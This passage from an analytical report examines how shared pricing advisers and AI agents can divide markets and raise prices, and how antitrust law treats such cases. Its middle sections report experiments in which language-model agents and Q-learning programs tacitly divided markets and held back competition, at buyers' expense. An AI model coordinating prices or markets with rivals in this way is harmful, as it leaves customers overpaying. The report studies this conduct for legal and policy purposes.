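Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a general version of this result, assuming that firms always notice entry into their home market and can set the best price there without knowing about other markets. If entry can go unnoticed, better information also helps firms catch cheats, so an intermediate amount of information may be best for the cartel. In their later model of an adviser that hides strong demand, secrecy sometimes leads the cartel to charge the wrong price. Secrecy doesn't cause that problem here, because each firm still knows its own territory.

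Some real cartels hid their members' sales figures from one another. Italian sellers of isostatic graphite, a material for making electrodes and semiconductors, passed a calculator around the table so that each could add its sales and see only the total. European makers of copper plumbing tubes at first shared each firm's sales in a spreadsheet, but later reported to a statistical bureau that returned only totals. Both cartels also divided up markets or customers. Sugaya and Wolitzky acknowledge that firms may simply be more willing to report their sales if rivals can't see them. Three of four cartels that relied heavily on such totals also protected home markets, compared with 10 of 20 others, but the sample is too small to show much.

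A shared adviser could easily provide this kind of privacy by collecting everyone's data and telling each client only about its own territory. It could also keep each client's recommendations private from the others. In another of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, an intermediary has one firm switch between high and low prices without telling the other firm which comes next. The second firm would enter the first firm's market if it knew a high price was coming, but stays out because it doesn't know. This is more a theoretical possibility than a prediction, since the proof covers only values of δ between 0.148 and 0.149.

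An adviser that keeps its clients' data confidential from one another may therefore still be helping them collude.

### How advice could divide a market

The law firm Steptoe describes two hypothetical ways a shared AI tool could divide a market. A tool that forecasts demand could send each client to areas with few competitors and advise it to leave areas where rivals are concentrated. A marketing tool could learn that campaigns are more profitable when clients don't pursue the same customers, and steer each client towards a different group.

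Divided markets don't require an adviser that aims to help its clients collude. In the two-product example, an adviser that maximised each client's profit separately would normally tell both firms to sell both products, because a firm that specialises can earn 200 more by entering its rival's market. But if each product a firm sells also required a sales team costing 250 per period, entering a market where the rival already sells 60 units would lose 50.

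If both firms already sell both products, neither wants to drop one, because even its more expensive product earns 106 after paying for the sales team. Selling both products is now a Nash equilibrium, and so is each firm specialising. Each firm earns 944 if both sell both products and 1,550 if each specialises. Two firms acting separately could remain in the first equilibrium indefinitely, while an adviser that served both could move them to the second at once. The adviser wouldn't need to threaten either firm, because specialising is each firm's most profitable response when the other specialises.

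Self-learning programs can divide customers even without an adviser coordinating them. Xu, Zhang and Zhao (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition*, simulated two sellers of identical products that set prices by Q-learning. Both sellers received the same labels sorting customers into groups, much as competing merchants on Alibaba or JD can use the same customer data from the platform. The programs had no record of past prices, so they could not follow a strategy of punishing price cuts.

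With two or more groups, one seller undercut the other and won the whole group in over 86 percent of cases, even when the labels were unrelated to what customers would pay. The winning price can be low, so this alone isn't collusion. But with two groups, 46 percent of groups went to a single seller at more than half of what customers were willing to pay. The learning rule credits each price with some of the profit the program expects from the next customer. A program that earns well in its own groups is therefore less likely to revise the high prices that lose it the other groups.

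More detailed labels weakened collusion. When customers differed in what they would pay, the programs earned 74 percent of the monopoly profit with a single group of customers and 26 percent with sixteen groups. Xu and colleagues therefore caution against treating every division that programs learn as an illegal agreement. But even the weaker collusion made customers overpay, since full competition would have left the sellers with almost no profit.

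Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found a similar pattern in search advertising. Two simulated advertisers used Q-learning to choose which of three keywords to bid on: their own brand name, their rival's and a neutral term. Bidding on all three is always the best choice for an advertiser considering only the current auction. In 18 of 50 simulations, however, each learned not to bid on the other's brand name. That raised their expected payoff from 0.3 to 0.6 per round, although occasionally one bid on the other's brand name and both competed for a while.

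### Language models in the two-product market

Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, had language models run the two firms in the example above, without the sales teams. Two copies of the same model played for 50 rounds. They could not communicate and were not told when the game would end. Each received prices and its own results from the last 15 rounds, and notes it had written for itself.

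The first version of the study used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. According to *Institutional AI*, the firms specialised almost completely in all ten runs in which their costs differed. A revised version tested six models, including GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.

Lin and colleagues measured division with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares. For two firms, it is 0.5 if they split a market equally and 1 if one has all of it. Under competition, the index in this market would be 0.54 for each product. In a GPT-4.1 run that Lin and colleagues present as representative, the index reached 1 for both products, and buyers' surplus fell to 73 percent of the competitive level. That is close to the 67 percent that buyers would keep if each firm specialised and charged the monopoly price. GPT-4.1 also divided the market when the costs were nearly equal,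 at 49 and 50.

But a divided market doesn't always have high prices. Lin and colleagues found that many models divided the market, while only a few held back output enough to hurt buyers. In one run, a Claude model noted that its rival had abandoned A and was making 85 units of B. That output would have pushed the price of B to 57.5 or less, below the competitive price of 63.3. *Institutional AI* reports that firms in the first version often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If each firm did this with a different product, buyers would be better off than under competition.

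Lin and colleagues also report that firms never returned to a product they had abandoned, although returning would have raised their short-run profit. They interpret this as fear of retaliation, and one GPT-4.1 firm's output did include a reminder to watch for "sudden retaliation". The prompt may have contributed, since it suggested that making very little of a product, "or even none", could be justified when costs were high. Firms would also have stayed out of abandoned products if their models had stopped experimenting. Tran and Yu's test could help distinguish these explanations by forcing one firm back into its rival's product and checking whether the rival retaliates.

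Newer models also divide the market, though less consistently. *Institutional AI* repeated the experiment with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a baseline for testing measures against collusion. In 90 runs without those measures, it classed the division as severe in 50 percent and as strong or severe in 71 percent. At costs of 40 and 50, the division counts as severe when a firm puts more than about 84 percent of its output into one product, whereas a competing firm would put 64 percent into it. These categories depend only on what each firm makes, so they don't show how often prices rose.

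### Division or ordinary specialisation?

Firms that compete as hard as they can may also end up in separate markets. In the two-product example, if making a rival's specialty cost 70 per unit instead of 50, neither firm could sell the other's product at a profit, so each would stay out of it even in full competition. Buyers would pay 70, the same price they pay when firms with costs of 40 and 50 divide the market.

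A more informative question is whether a firm is staying out of a market it could profitably enter. When the costs are 49 and 50, entering the rival's market would raise a firm's profit by about 23 percent for one period, so the cost difference doesn't explain why it stays out, though a fixed expense such as the sales team might. An investigator would therefore need to know the cost of entry, which is harder to observe than a price.

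Specialisation can also be efficient overall and still hurt buyers. In the version with sales teams, the firms gain 1,211 by specialising, partly because they need two teams instead of four, while buyers lose 889.

### Cases involving software

There is much less evidence from real markets about division than about pricing. Steptoe finds little legal precedent on AI tools that do anything other than set prices, and there seems to be no field study of market division comparable to those of rents and fuel prices. Dividing markets without AI is a familiar offence. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which the European Commission fined the food-delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million, partly for dividing geographic markets between them.

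The clearest case involving software comes from Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator. Its *Infringement by Economy Energy, E (Gas and Electricity) and Dyball Associates* (2019) found that two energy suppliers had an agreement or concerted practice to share markets or allocate customers. Between January and September 2016, they avoided targeting each other's customers in face-to-face sales. Dyball, a software and consultancy firm, designed and maintained the systems the suppliers used to share customers' meter details and block sales to each other's customers. Ofgem fined the three companies a total of £870,000.

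Brazil's competition authority, CADE, condemned a software company and an association of driving schools and licensing agents in 2016. According to the law firm BMA, the association used the company's system to distribute students among the schools and to issue price lists that the members had agreed on in meetings. In both cases, people decided to collude and used software to carry out the plan, which Ezrachi and Stucke would call the messenger scenario. BMA says people played some part in every known case of collusion through algorithms, in Brazil and abroad.

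## When using the same adviser counts as an agreement

The energy suppliers that Ofgem fined had an understanding with each other, but hotels or landlords that buy advice from the same vendor may have only their separate contracts with it. American courts must decide when those contracts and the clients' use of the advice amount to an agreement among competitors, while European and British law requires less than an agreement.

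### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans contracts in restraint of trade. Read literally, it would ban most ordinary business contracts, because any contract limits what its parties can do. The Supreme Court therefore decided early on that the section bans only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to show both that the defendants had an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably.

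Courts usually judge whether an agreement is reasonable under the "rule of reason", by studying the market and weighing the harm to competition against any benefits. They skip this analysis for a few kinds of agreement. Competitors who agree to fix prices or divide markets break the law "per se", which means the court presumes the harm and the firms can't defend themselves by arguing that their prices were fair.

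Market division belongs in the same category as price-fixing because it removes every kind of competition, including on quality and service. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), two companies that sold bar exam preparation courses agreed that one would stay out of Georgia and the other out of the rest of the country. The price of the Georgia course promptly rose from $150 to more than $400. The Supreme Court held the agreement unlawful on its face, and said it made no difference whether the companies had competed in those territories before.

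The per se rule can condemn an efficient arrangement. In the two-product example with sales teams, the firms gain more by specialising than buyers lose, but firms that agreed to specialise couldn't use this as a defence. In return, courts avoid a long trial over the savings that every cartel would claim.

The per se rule covers only agreements among competitors, so a hotel's contract with its software vendor isn't enough. In a hub-and-spoke case, the plaintiff also has to show a rim, which is an agreement among the hotels themselves.

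### How a court infers a rim

Colluding firms rarely sign an agreement, so courts allow plaintiffs to prove a rim with circumstantial evidence. The classic example is *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). In July 1934 the manager of two affiliated Texas cinema chains sent the same letter to eight film distributors and listed all eight as addressees. He asked them to require the cheaper cinemas that showed films after his own to charge at least 25 cents for an evening ticket and not to show the films in double bills. The distributors imposed these conditions in several Texas cities, though there was no direct evidence that they had discussed the plan with each other.

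The Supreme Court inferred an agreement anyway. Each distributor knew the others had received the same proposal, and each risked losing business if it acted alone but stood to profit if they all acted together. The conditions broke sharply with past practice, and the distributors did not call the executives who could have testified about whether they had agreed. The Court held that it was enough that the distributors had joined in "knowing that concerted action was contemplated and invited".

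In the introduction's two-firm example, a firm that raises its price from 4 to 5.5 while its rival stays at 4 earns 13.5 instead of 18. If both firms raise their prices, each earns 20.25. A firm that raises its price and keeps it there therefore probably expects its rival to do the same.

Buying pricing software is much weaker evidence of an agreement. With the numbers used earlier for Harrington and Ortner's model, a firm that subscribes alone still gains 0.5 per market segment before the fee, so it has a reason to subscribe whatever its rivals do. A firm is behaving more like the film distributors if it keeps accepting recommendations that would lose it money unless its rivals accepted theirs.

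Courts now divide such evidence into parallel conduct and plus factors. Parallel conduct alone is not enough, because competitors often react to the same events in the same way. The Third Circuit lists three main plus factors: a motive to fix prices, conduct that would make no sense in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as assurances between competitors.

### *Gibson*: separate contracts with one vendor

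In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (August 2025), the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on shared pricing software. Guests of Las Vegas Strip hotels had sued several hotel operators and Cendyn, the vendor of Rainmaker. A trial court dismissed the suit, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal.

The guests first claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its advice. They dropped this claim on appeal, so the judges had to assume that the hotels had no such agreement. The guests still claimed that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn, taken together, had raised room prices.

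The guests alleged that the hotels gave Cendyn private data, that a hotel could put the software on "autopilot", and that Cendyn advertised an acceptance rate of 90 percent, but they did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's private data to price another's rooms. One of Cendyn's tools collected competitors' rates, but only public ones.

The court accepted that a licence is an agreement, but found that these licences did not restrain trade in hotel rooms. They required Cendyn to supply software and the hotels to pay for it. A hotel could still ignore the recommended rate or buy other software as well.

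The court also reasoned that advice from a common source leaves hotels with as much reason to compete as before. It imagined a research firm that tells several hotels that their guests like to sleep late. All the hotels might start selling late check-out, but they would still want to win guests from each other.

That example fits a vendor that supplies information better than one that recommends prices. The clients of Harrington and Ortner's vendor would still like to undercut each other, as the court supposed, but they follow its advice because they would otherwise lose the software. The court did not consider this kind of vendor.

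The most disputed part of the ruling concerns the rule of reason, which courts normally apply to contracts between a supplier and its customer. The Ninth Circuit compared Cendyn to a hotel's tax adviser and concluded that Cendyn wasn't a supplier in the relevant sense, because software is not an ingredient of a hotel room. It therefore treated the licences as ordinary sales contracts that needed no such review. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* objects that this creates a new class of exempt agreements and conflicts with a 1918 Supreme Court decision. Hovenkamp also writes that the court's approach "seems quite wrong".

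The judges worried that if they accepted the guests' argument, a hotel might have to defend its room rates in court because it had hired a painter for its dining room. The argument raised that worry because it relied on little more than a contract followed by higher prices. But a court could easily distinguish a painter from a company that recommends room rates.

The court said its analysis might have been different if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information among them. It also said that hotels could still be liable for agreeing to follow non-binding recommendations, and it did not decide whether a firm restrains trade by giving an outsider the final say over its prices. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 20 April 2026.

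### *Cornish-Adebiyi*: an agreement through the software

Three months later, on 29 July, the Third Circuit reached the opposite result in a case about the same vendor. The Atlantic City guests still claimed that the hotels had agreed with each other through the software, a claim the Las Vegas guests had dropped. They relied mainly on circumstantial evidence.

The trial court had found no parallel conduct because the hotels signed up over fourteen years. The Third Circuit looked instead at the period from mid-2018, when all the hotels were continuously using the software and charging the rates it recommended. Their results also moved together. According to the guests, average room rates rose by $15 to $60 by 2019 while occupancy fell at every hotel except Hard Rock, which had only opened in 2018. In 2022 the hotels rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more.

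The court added that the dates of adoption might not matter, since collusion could begin later, once more competitors supplied data. That is plausible, but a hotel that bought the software in 2004 could hardly have been counting on a rival that bought it in 2018 to use it too. The gradual adoption therefore still makes the case weaker than *Interstate Circuit*, where all eight distributors were answering the same letter.

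**Motive and self-interest.** As evidence of motive, the guests cited the hotels' struggles with debt since the 2008 recession, in a market with few competitors and high barriers to entry. They also argued that the hotels acted against their own interests by keeping rates high while their rooms emptied. A casino-hotel with empty rooms has an extra reason to cut its rates, because guests also gamble. In 2017, gambling produced about 72 percent of the casino industry's revenue in Atlantic City, and rooms about 11 percent. The court could think of "no other explanation" than collusion for the hotels' behavior.

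There is at least one other explanation, which the Ninth Circuit had already accepted. The Las Vegas guests also complained that the software had shifted casino-hotels from filling rooms to charging more for each one. The judges replied that a firm is expected to maximise its profit. A casino might discover, for example, that people who come for a cheap room don't gamble much. The hotels' records could show whether this was true in Atlantic City.

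The Third Circuit acknowledged that in a market with few sellers, motive and apparent self-sacrifice may only show that rivals are watching each other, so the pooled data matters more. The guests alleged that each hotel knew its recommended rates drew on its competitors' private data, and knew that its competitors knew this too. They also alleged that Cendyn had told the hotels that if they all used the platform, each could charge significantly more than by pricing independently. If so, Cendyn's message was close to the cinema manager's letter, because it invited each hotel to join a plan that depended on the others taking part.

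Competitors may lawfully exchange information, but an exchange can support an inference that they fixed prices. The court saw few legitimate reasons for firms to let competitors benefit from their current, private data on prices and occupancy. The guests also offered more traditional evidence, citing industry events where the hotels could have conspired.

**Control over prices.** The hotels argued that they could override any recommendation. The court replied that competitors fix prices when they agree on them, even if they don't always keep to the agreement. The two appeals courts take similar views on this point. The Ninth Circuit cited a 1960 ruling that Californian car dealers had broken the law by agreeing to use a price list that none of them had to follow.

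Acceptance rates still matter as evidence. The Third Circuit thought 90 percent acceptance, together with the obstacles to overriding a recommended price, pointed to an agreement. It said a claim might well fail if clients routinely departed from the recommendations. The dispute over RealPage's acceptance rate could therefore be important in similar cases.

### The spreadsheet objection

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that supported the hotels, asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using Excel spreadsheets with the same pricing formula, and whether retailers would break it by buying the same market survey.

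The Third Circuit took the warning seriously but thought the comparison to spreadsheets left out too much. The hotels allegedly shared a pool of private data, each confident that the others wouldn't undercut it, whereas firms with identical spreadsheets each use their own copy. The court compared this to an example from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who said that if it would be wrong for "a guy named Bob" to collect every firm's confidential pricing strategy and tell them all what to charge, it is probably wrong for an algorithm to do it too.

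Ohlhausen's test works well for pooled data, but it is less helpful for shopkeepers who each ask the same chatbot for a price. They give the chatbot no confidential strategy, and it may have no record that they are competitors. They are more like the petrol stations with the same formula, even though the experiments with language models suggest that prices could be well above the competitive level.

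The court decided only that the guests' claim was plausible. At this stage, a plaintiff must allege enough facts to create a reasonable expectation that the evidence will reveal an illegal agreement, but does not have to show that one is probable. The guests can now demand documents and testimony, and will face a higher burden later.

### Do the two rulings conflict?

| | *Gibson* (Las Vegas) | *Cornish-Adebiyi* (Atlantic City) |
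|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the hotels | Claim dropped on appeal | Main claim |
| Rivals' private data used in recommendations | Not alleged | Alleged |
| Acceptance, according to Cendyn | 90 percent | 90 percent |
| Overriding a recommendation | Requires permission | Requires permission, for "extreme circumstances"; Cendyn scores hotels on it |
| Result | Dismissed | Goes ahead |

Law firms disagree about how much the courts' rulings conflict. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes the rulings as largely reconcilable, because the Atlantic City guests made the allegations that were missing in the Las Vegas case. Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that claims can survive if competitors allegedly pooled sensitive data, and will fail otherwise. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*,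 accept that the allegations differ, but argue that opposite results about the same software could still be a split that interests the Supreme Court.

The legal tests seem compatible, but the courts read similar behaviour by casino-hotels very differently, and neither knew whether Rainmaker pools data. So the same product could be the subject of a serious conspiracy case in New Jersey and a dismissed one in Nevada because the guests' lawyers wrote different things in their complaints.

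In August 2026 Goerlich and colleagues expected the Atlantic City defendants to ask the Supreme Court for review. The ordinary 90-day deadline ran out on 27 October, although an extension or a request for a rehearing would have moved it. The Justice Department has supported the plaintiffs in such cases under both the Biden and Trump administrations, which could encourage the Court to take the case. But the Court often prefers to wait until the facts are better developed and more appeals courts have ruled.

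### Rent software in the trial courts

Before either appeal, in December 2023, a federal judge in Tennessee refused to dismiss apartment renters' claims against RealPage and many landlords. In a passage that Hovenkamp quotes, the judge described landlords who agreed to set prices using a pool of their competitors' private data and reasonably believed their competitors were doing the same. He nevertheless chose to assess the claims under the rule of reason.

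A year later, in *Duffy v. Yardi Systems* (2024), a federal judge in Seattle allowed a per se claim over a competing rent program to proceed. He read the complaint as alleging that Yardi invited landlords to share sensitive data in return for higher rents, and that they accepted by signing up. This is essentially the reasoning of *Interstate Circuit*.

The choice of rule could decide such a case. Under the rule of reason, landlords could point to Calder-Wang and Kim's finding that users of pricing software cut rents faster than others in the 2009 recession. That finding would be no defence under the per se rule once the renters had proved an agreement to fix prices. Law360's *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals* reports that landlords settled with the renters, so the Tennessee litigation won't resolve the question for other courts. Trial courts still reach different results.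 Arnold & Porter note that in March 2026 an Illinois judge dismissed *Segal v. Amadeus*, a suit against a travel-technology company.

### Concerted practices in Europe

Article 101 of the EU's main competition rules forbids both anticompetitive agreements and concerted practices, in which competitors knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. The UK's Competition Act 1998 has a nearly identical ban. Firms may watch their rivals and adapt to them, so tacit collusion is lawful. But even indirect contact between competitors can be unlawful if it reduces their uncertainty about what their rivals will do.

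The EU's Court of Justice applied this idea to a shared platform in *Eturas* (2016), the travel-booking case that Stucke described to the US Senate. Lithuanian travel agents sold trips through a common online system. In August 2009 its administrator announced the 3 percent cap on discounts in a message through the system, then changed the software to apply it. Agents could still offer larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps. Lithuania's competition authority fined the system's owner and 30 agents, although it had no evidence that the agents had discussed the cap with each other.

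The Court of Justice held that a national court can't convict an agent solely because a message was sent, since that doesn't prove the agent read it. But the court can infer from other evidence that the agent knew about it. The court then presumes that the agent took part unless the agent publicly distanced itself from the cap, reported it to the authorities or rebutted the presumption in another way, such as by showing that it regularly gave larger discounts. A clear objection to the administrator could be enough, because an agent might not know who else had received the message.

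Under this approach, a firm that knows about a common restriction and keeps using the system without objecting risks being found part of an agreement. That is easier to prove than the "rim" required in American law, an agreement among the competitors themselves. But the message the agents received stated the restriction openly, whereas a client of Rainmaker or RealPage normally sees only its own recommended price. An authority would still have to show what the client knew about how the software produced that price.

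British courts have faced a similar problem with retailers that share information through a supplier. In *JJB Sports v. Office of Fair Trading* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that there is a concerted practice when one retailer tells a supplier its future prices and the supplier passes them to another retailer, if the first retailer can be taken to intend that the supplier will use the information to influence the market, and the second knows how the supplier got the information and uses it in setting its own prices. Pricing software can pass information between firms in a similar way, even if the second firm never sees the first firm's prices. It is less clear whether a firm that receives only a recommendation based on a rival's information "uses" that information.

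### Collective dominance

European law also has a rule that doesn't depend on contact between competitors. Article 102 forbids firms to abuse a dominant position, which several independent firms can hold together. EU courts ask whether each firm can see what the others are doing, whether the threat of retaliation deters them from departing from their common conduct, and whether customers or outside competitors could undermine that conduct. A shared adviser could help its clients monitor one another and make the threat of retaliation more effective.

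The European Commission adopted its *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* on 3 September 2026. According to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*, the guidelines note that authorities have rarely used Article 102 against firms that are collectively dominant through tacit coordination, but add that "enforcement may still be warranted in certain situations". The example given is the use of algorithms, which covers much more than sharing an adviser.

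The guidelines will probably be of limited use against high prices. Dominance is lawful unless firms abuse it, and the guidelines cover only exclusionary abuse, meaning conduct that shuts out competitors. Article 102 also forbids unfair prices, but as a separate kind of abuse. The guidelines would fit better if an adviser's clients used the adviser to drive a discounter out of the market. They bind only the Commission, though the Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority's *The Commission published guidelines on the assessment of abuse* notes that they may guide national courts and authorities.

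### Is existing law enough?

Hovenkamp thinks American law can handle shared pricing software. The Sherman Act doesn't specify who has to make the agreement. If a vendor gets each client to commit to charging the recommended price, he considers that a price-fixing conspiracy, even if the clients never deal with each other. If the vendor only circulates information, courts can use a century of decisions about trade associations. In 1921 the Supreme Court condemned an exchange of detailed price and sales reports among hardwood producers, and in 1925 it allowed flooring manufacturers to share averages and past sales.

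This interpretation goes further than courts have so far. The Third Circuit requires an agreement among the competitors before it will apply the per se rule, and the Ninth Circuit expressly left open the case of a client that gives a vendor binding control over its prices. Existing law may be sufficient under Hovenkamp's reading but not under the courts'.

Harrington is more pessimistic in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018). He considers a case like Ezrachi and Stucke's digital eye, in which managers independently install programs that teach themselves to collude, and argues that this does not violate Section 1 because there is no meeting of minds.

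According to Harrington, courts focus on communication partly because they can't observe a manager's reasons for setting a high price. They can, however, examine a pricing program and test how it responds when a rival cuts its price. He therefore proposes that the law directly prohibit certain pricing algorithms, such as those that reward rivals for high prices and punish them for low ones. Researchers would first have to identify which features cause collusion, so that the ban did not also catch programs that help firms respond to demand or costs.

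His proposal avoids the need to prove an agreement, but it would miss some cases in later experiments. Many of Lee's language models kept prices high while doing little to punish price cuts. It also would not cover Harrington and Ortner's vendor, whose clients have no agreement with each other but still leave buyers somewhat worse off by sharing its software.

The Third Circuit did not disagree with researchers who doubt that current law is fully equipped for future technology. The dispute is therefore mostly about cases without pooled data, a commitment to follow the advice or other signs of an understanding. Existing law can probably reach the firms when such evidence exists, but otherwise American courts have little basis for finding an agreement. It is not yet known how much of the harm from shared advisers occurs without such evidence.

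### Liability when nobody meant to collude

A firm is generally responsible for what its software does. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee or consultant working under the firm's control. But this responsibility matters only if the software's actions amount to an agreement or a concerted practice.

An agreement is easiest to argue when AI agents exchange messages. In the simulated market with a chat channel, models agreed on minimum prices, which would plainly be price-fixing if two sales managers had done it. American contract law already allows software to bind its owner. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person was aware of it. A court could apply the same logic to Section 1. However, Hovenkamp writes that liability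 depends on what the human participants agreed to do, which would make it much harder to establish liability for a deal between two unsupervised agents.

Intent also affects the penalty. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a criminal antitrust conviction requires proof of intent, while a civil plaintiff can rely on an agreement's anticompetitive effects. In the EU and the UK, authorities can fine firms for negligent as well as deliberate conduct. A firm might be negligent if it connects a pricing agent to a market and never checks whether the agent is dealing with competitors.

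*VM Remonts* (2016) is the EU case closest to an adviser colluding without its client's knowledge. It involved a Latvian tender to supply food to schools. A consultant who was helping one company with its bid used that bid to prepare offers for two competitors, setting the prices about 5 percent apart. The Court of Justice held that a firm is liable for an independent adviser's conduct only if the adviser was working under the firm's direction or control, the firm knew about the plan to collude and meant to contribute, or the firm could reasonably have foreseen the adviser's conduct and accepted the risk.

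Foreseeability may be the most important of these conditions for firms that use AI advisers. A hotel will have trouble arguing that it could not foresee coordinated prices if it knows that its vendor also advises the hotel next door and collects private data from both. A shopkeeper who asks a chatbot for a price can make that argument more easily, but it is weaker now that researchers have published experiments in which language models set prices above the competitive level.

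Vendors can be liable too. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the Court of Justice upheld fines on a consultancy that had organised meetings and collected sales data for cartels in plastic additives, even though it sold no additives. Unlike that consultancy, which knew it was helping its clients collude, the developer of a general-purpose chatbot may not know that two competing shops are using it to set their prices.

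## Limits on data and software design

Proving that rivals agreed can take years, so governments have also begun to regulate pricing software directly. The most detailed rules are in RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department, proposed in November 2025. A federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*), and a Justice Department filing from July describes the judgment as entered.

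### What data RealPage can still use

The strictest limits apply at runtime, when the software calculates a rent for a particular apartment. It may then use the landlord's own records and public data, but generally not another landlord's private data, however old. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) defines public data as anything the general public can readily find out, including the rent and discounts a building would quote to a prospective tenant.

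There are two exceptions. RealPage can use records from a surrogate building in another metropolitan area if a building has less than two years of history and its owner has no comparable building. It can't use the same surrogate for competing owners in one area. It can also keep using survey data collected before 30 September 2024, but can't run new surveys.

RealPage can train its models on other landlords' private data if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from a lease still in effect. But it can use those landlords' rents only to train AI Supply II, the model that predicts whether a tenant will renew at a given rent, and not to work out the market rate.

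The settlement also limits what RealPage's models may learn about geography. The three existing models may learn differences between states but not between smaller areas, and new models trained on competitors' private data may not learn geographic differences at all. The Department of Justice reasons that states tend to be larger than the local markets described in its complaint. But the judgment counts the District of Columbia as a state, so an existing model could apparently still learn something specific to the city of Washington.

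The age limit alone would probably do little to prevent collusion. In the introduction's example, collusion can last if each firm values next period's profit at 53 percent or more of this period's. If a price cut went undetected for a year, the same threshold would apply to next year's profit, which most businesses value at well over 53 percent of this year's. The runtime ban and the limit on local detail matter more, because they keep the software from using private data to respond to a particular competitor at all.

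The wording may leave a gap for Lease Rent Options (LRO), which relies on data that landlords enter about their competitors. RealPage can't train models on such data or pass them to another landlord. But the definition used in the runtime ban doesn't cover them, so a landlord who learned a competitor's occupancy by phone could apparently enter it and get a rent based on it. The department may read the judgment more strictly, since it says the software will rely solely on an owner's own data and public data. The gap could matter because Calder-Wang and Kim found about as much evidence of coordination among LRO's users as among YieldStar's.

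### Changes to the software

The settlement also changes most of the features that, according to the government, held rents up.

| Feature | Before | Under the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Market range | Recommendations could go above the maximum but not below the minimum | Landlords can let recommendations go as far below the range as above it |
| Governor | Rents rose on good days and held steady on bad ones | The same percentage limit applies to increases and cuts, and the landlord sets it |
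| Revenue protection | The software lowered its leasing target when demand was weak | It can't lower the target, except to round it |
| Sold-out floor plans | The software recommended the highest rent among the building's peers | It can use only the building's own information |
| Automatic acceptance | RealPage set default limits | Each landlord sets its own limits |
| Declining a recommendation | Managers wrote a reason and an advisor reviewed it | RealPage can't discourage or impede it |

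The new governor rule removes an upward bias. In the earlier example with an average rent of $2,000, the old rule's recommendations averaged $2,020. A limit of 1 percent in both directions would give $2,020 on a good day and $1,980 on a bad one, for an average of $2,000.

The rule on the market range is weaker because it apparently lets landlords keep a floor if they want one. The floor would now have to come from public data, but it could still discourage landlords from undercutting their neighbours.

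RealPage also can't pay or otherwise reward landlords for accepting recommendations, or its own staff for persuading them to. At user meetings, it can't hold discussions of pricing strategies or of market trends based on private data.

### The monitor and the lack of a penalty

The government will choose a monitor, paid by RealPage, to check compliance for three years. It can extend the monitor's term by up to 18 months. The monitor can interview employees, inspect the code and obtain documents on how RealPage trains its models. The monitor's annual reports go to the government, which generally can't share them outside the executive branch except in legal proceedings. Renters and researchers may therefore never find out how well the limits worked.

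The judgment lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four. During the first five years, the department can ask the court for further measures if the judgment has failed to fix the problem.

RealPage admits no wrongdoing and pays no financial penalty (Real Estate News, *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit*, 2025). The judgment neither helps nor prevents private claims for damages. It also didn't end every government case. WSOC-TV confirmed with North Carolina's attorney general that the state's own suit was still active when the judge approved the deal.

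Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group, called the settlement a sham. "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing!" he said in a statement that Common Dreams published. RealPage's lawyer told ProPublica that the company believes its use of data has led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

Hepner is right that an agreement to fix prices remains illegal whatever data the firms use. But the settlement doesn't make such an agreement lawful, and its design rules apply even if the software uses only public data. His objection is stronger as a warning to legislators who might copy only the settlement's limits on data.

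### Settlements with landlords

The Justice Department has also settled with five landlords: Cortland in January 2025, Greystar in August 2025, LivCor in December 2025, Willow Bridge in July 2026 and Pinnacle in September 2026. Judge William Osteen approved the Greystar settlement, which covers a company managing over 820,000 apartments, in March 2026, according to Courthouse News.

The two most recent settlements address management companies as shared advisers. A management company often sets rents for buildings that belong to competing owners, so it can coordinate those rents without an outside vendor. Willow Bridge manages more than 240,000 apartments and has its own pricing program, RaMI. Its settlement, which the Department of Justice explains in a July filing, bars it from pooling rents or occupancy from different owners in RaMI, even if all of them are its clients. The company can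 license RaMI to others on similar terms, which could give RealPage more competition.

The terms for outside software are similar for both companies. According to the Department of Justice, Pinnacle can't use a product that draws on other landlords' private data or has a rent floor based on competitors' rents, and it can't agree with a competing manager to use a particular product. If it uses an outside product, it must accept a monitor unless the vendor certifies that the product complies. Pinnacle also can't use algorithms trained on anyone else's data, a term that is on its face stricter than RealPage's settlement.

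Most of the money comes from the court-approved settlements in the renters' class action. Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website, lists a fund of $359,925,000. The fund covers people who rented in buildings licensed to use RealPage's pricing software at any time between October 2018 and November 2025.

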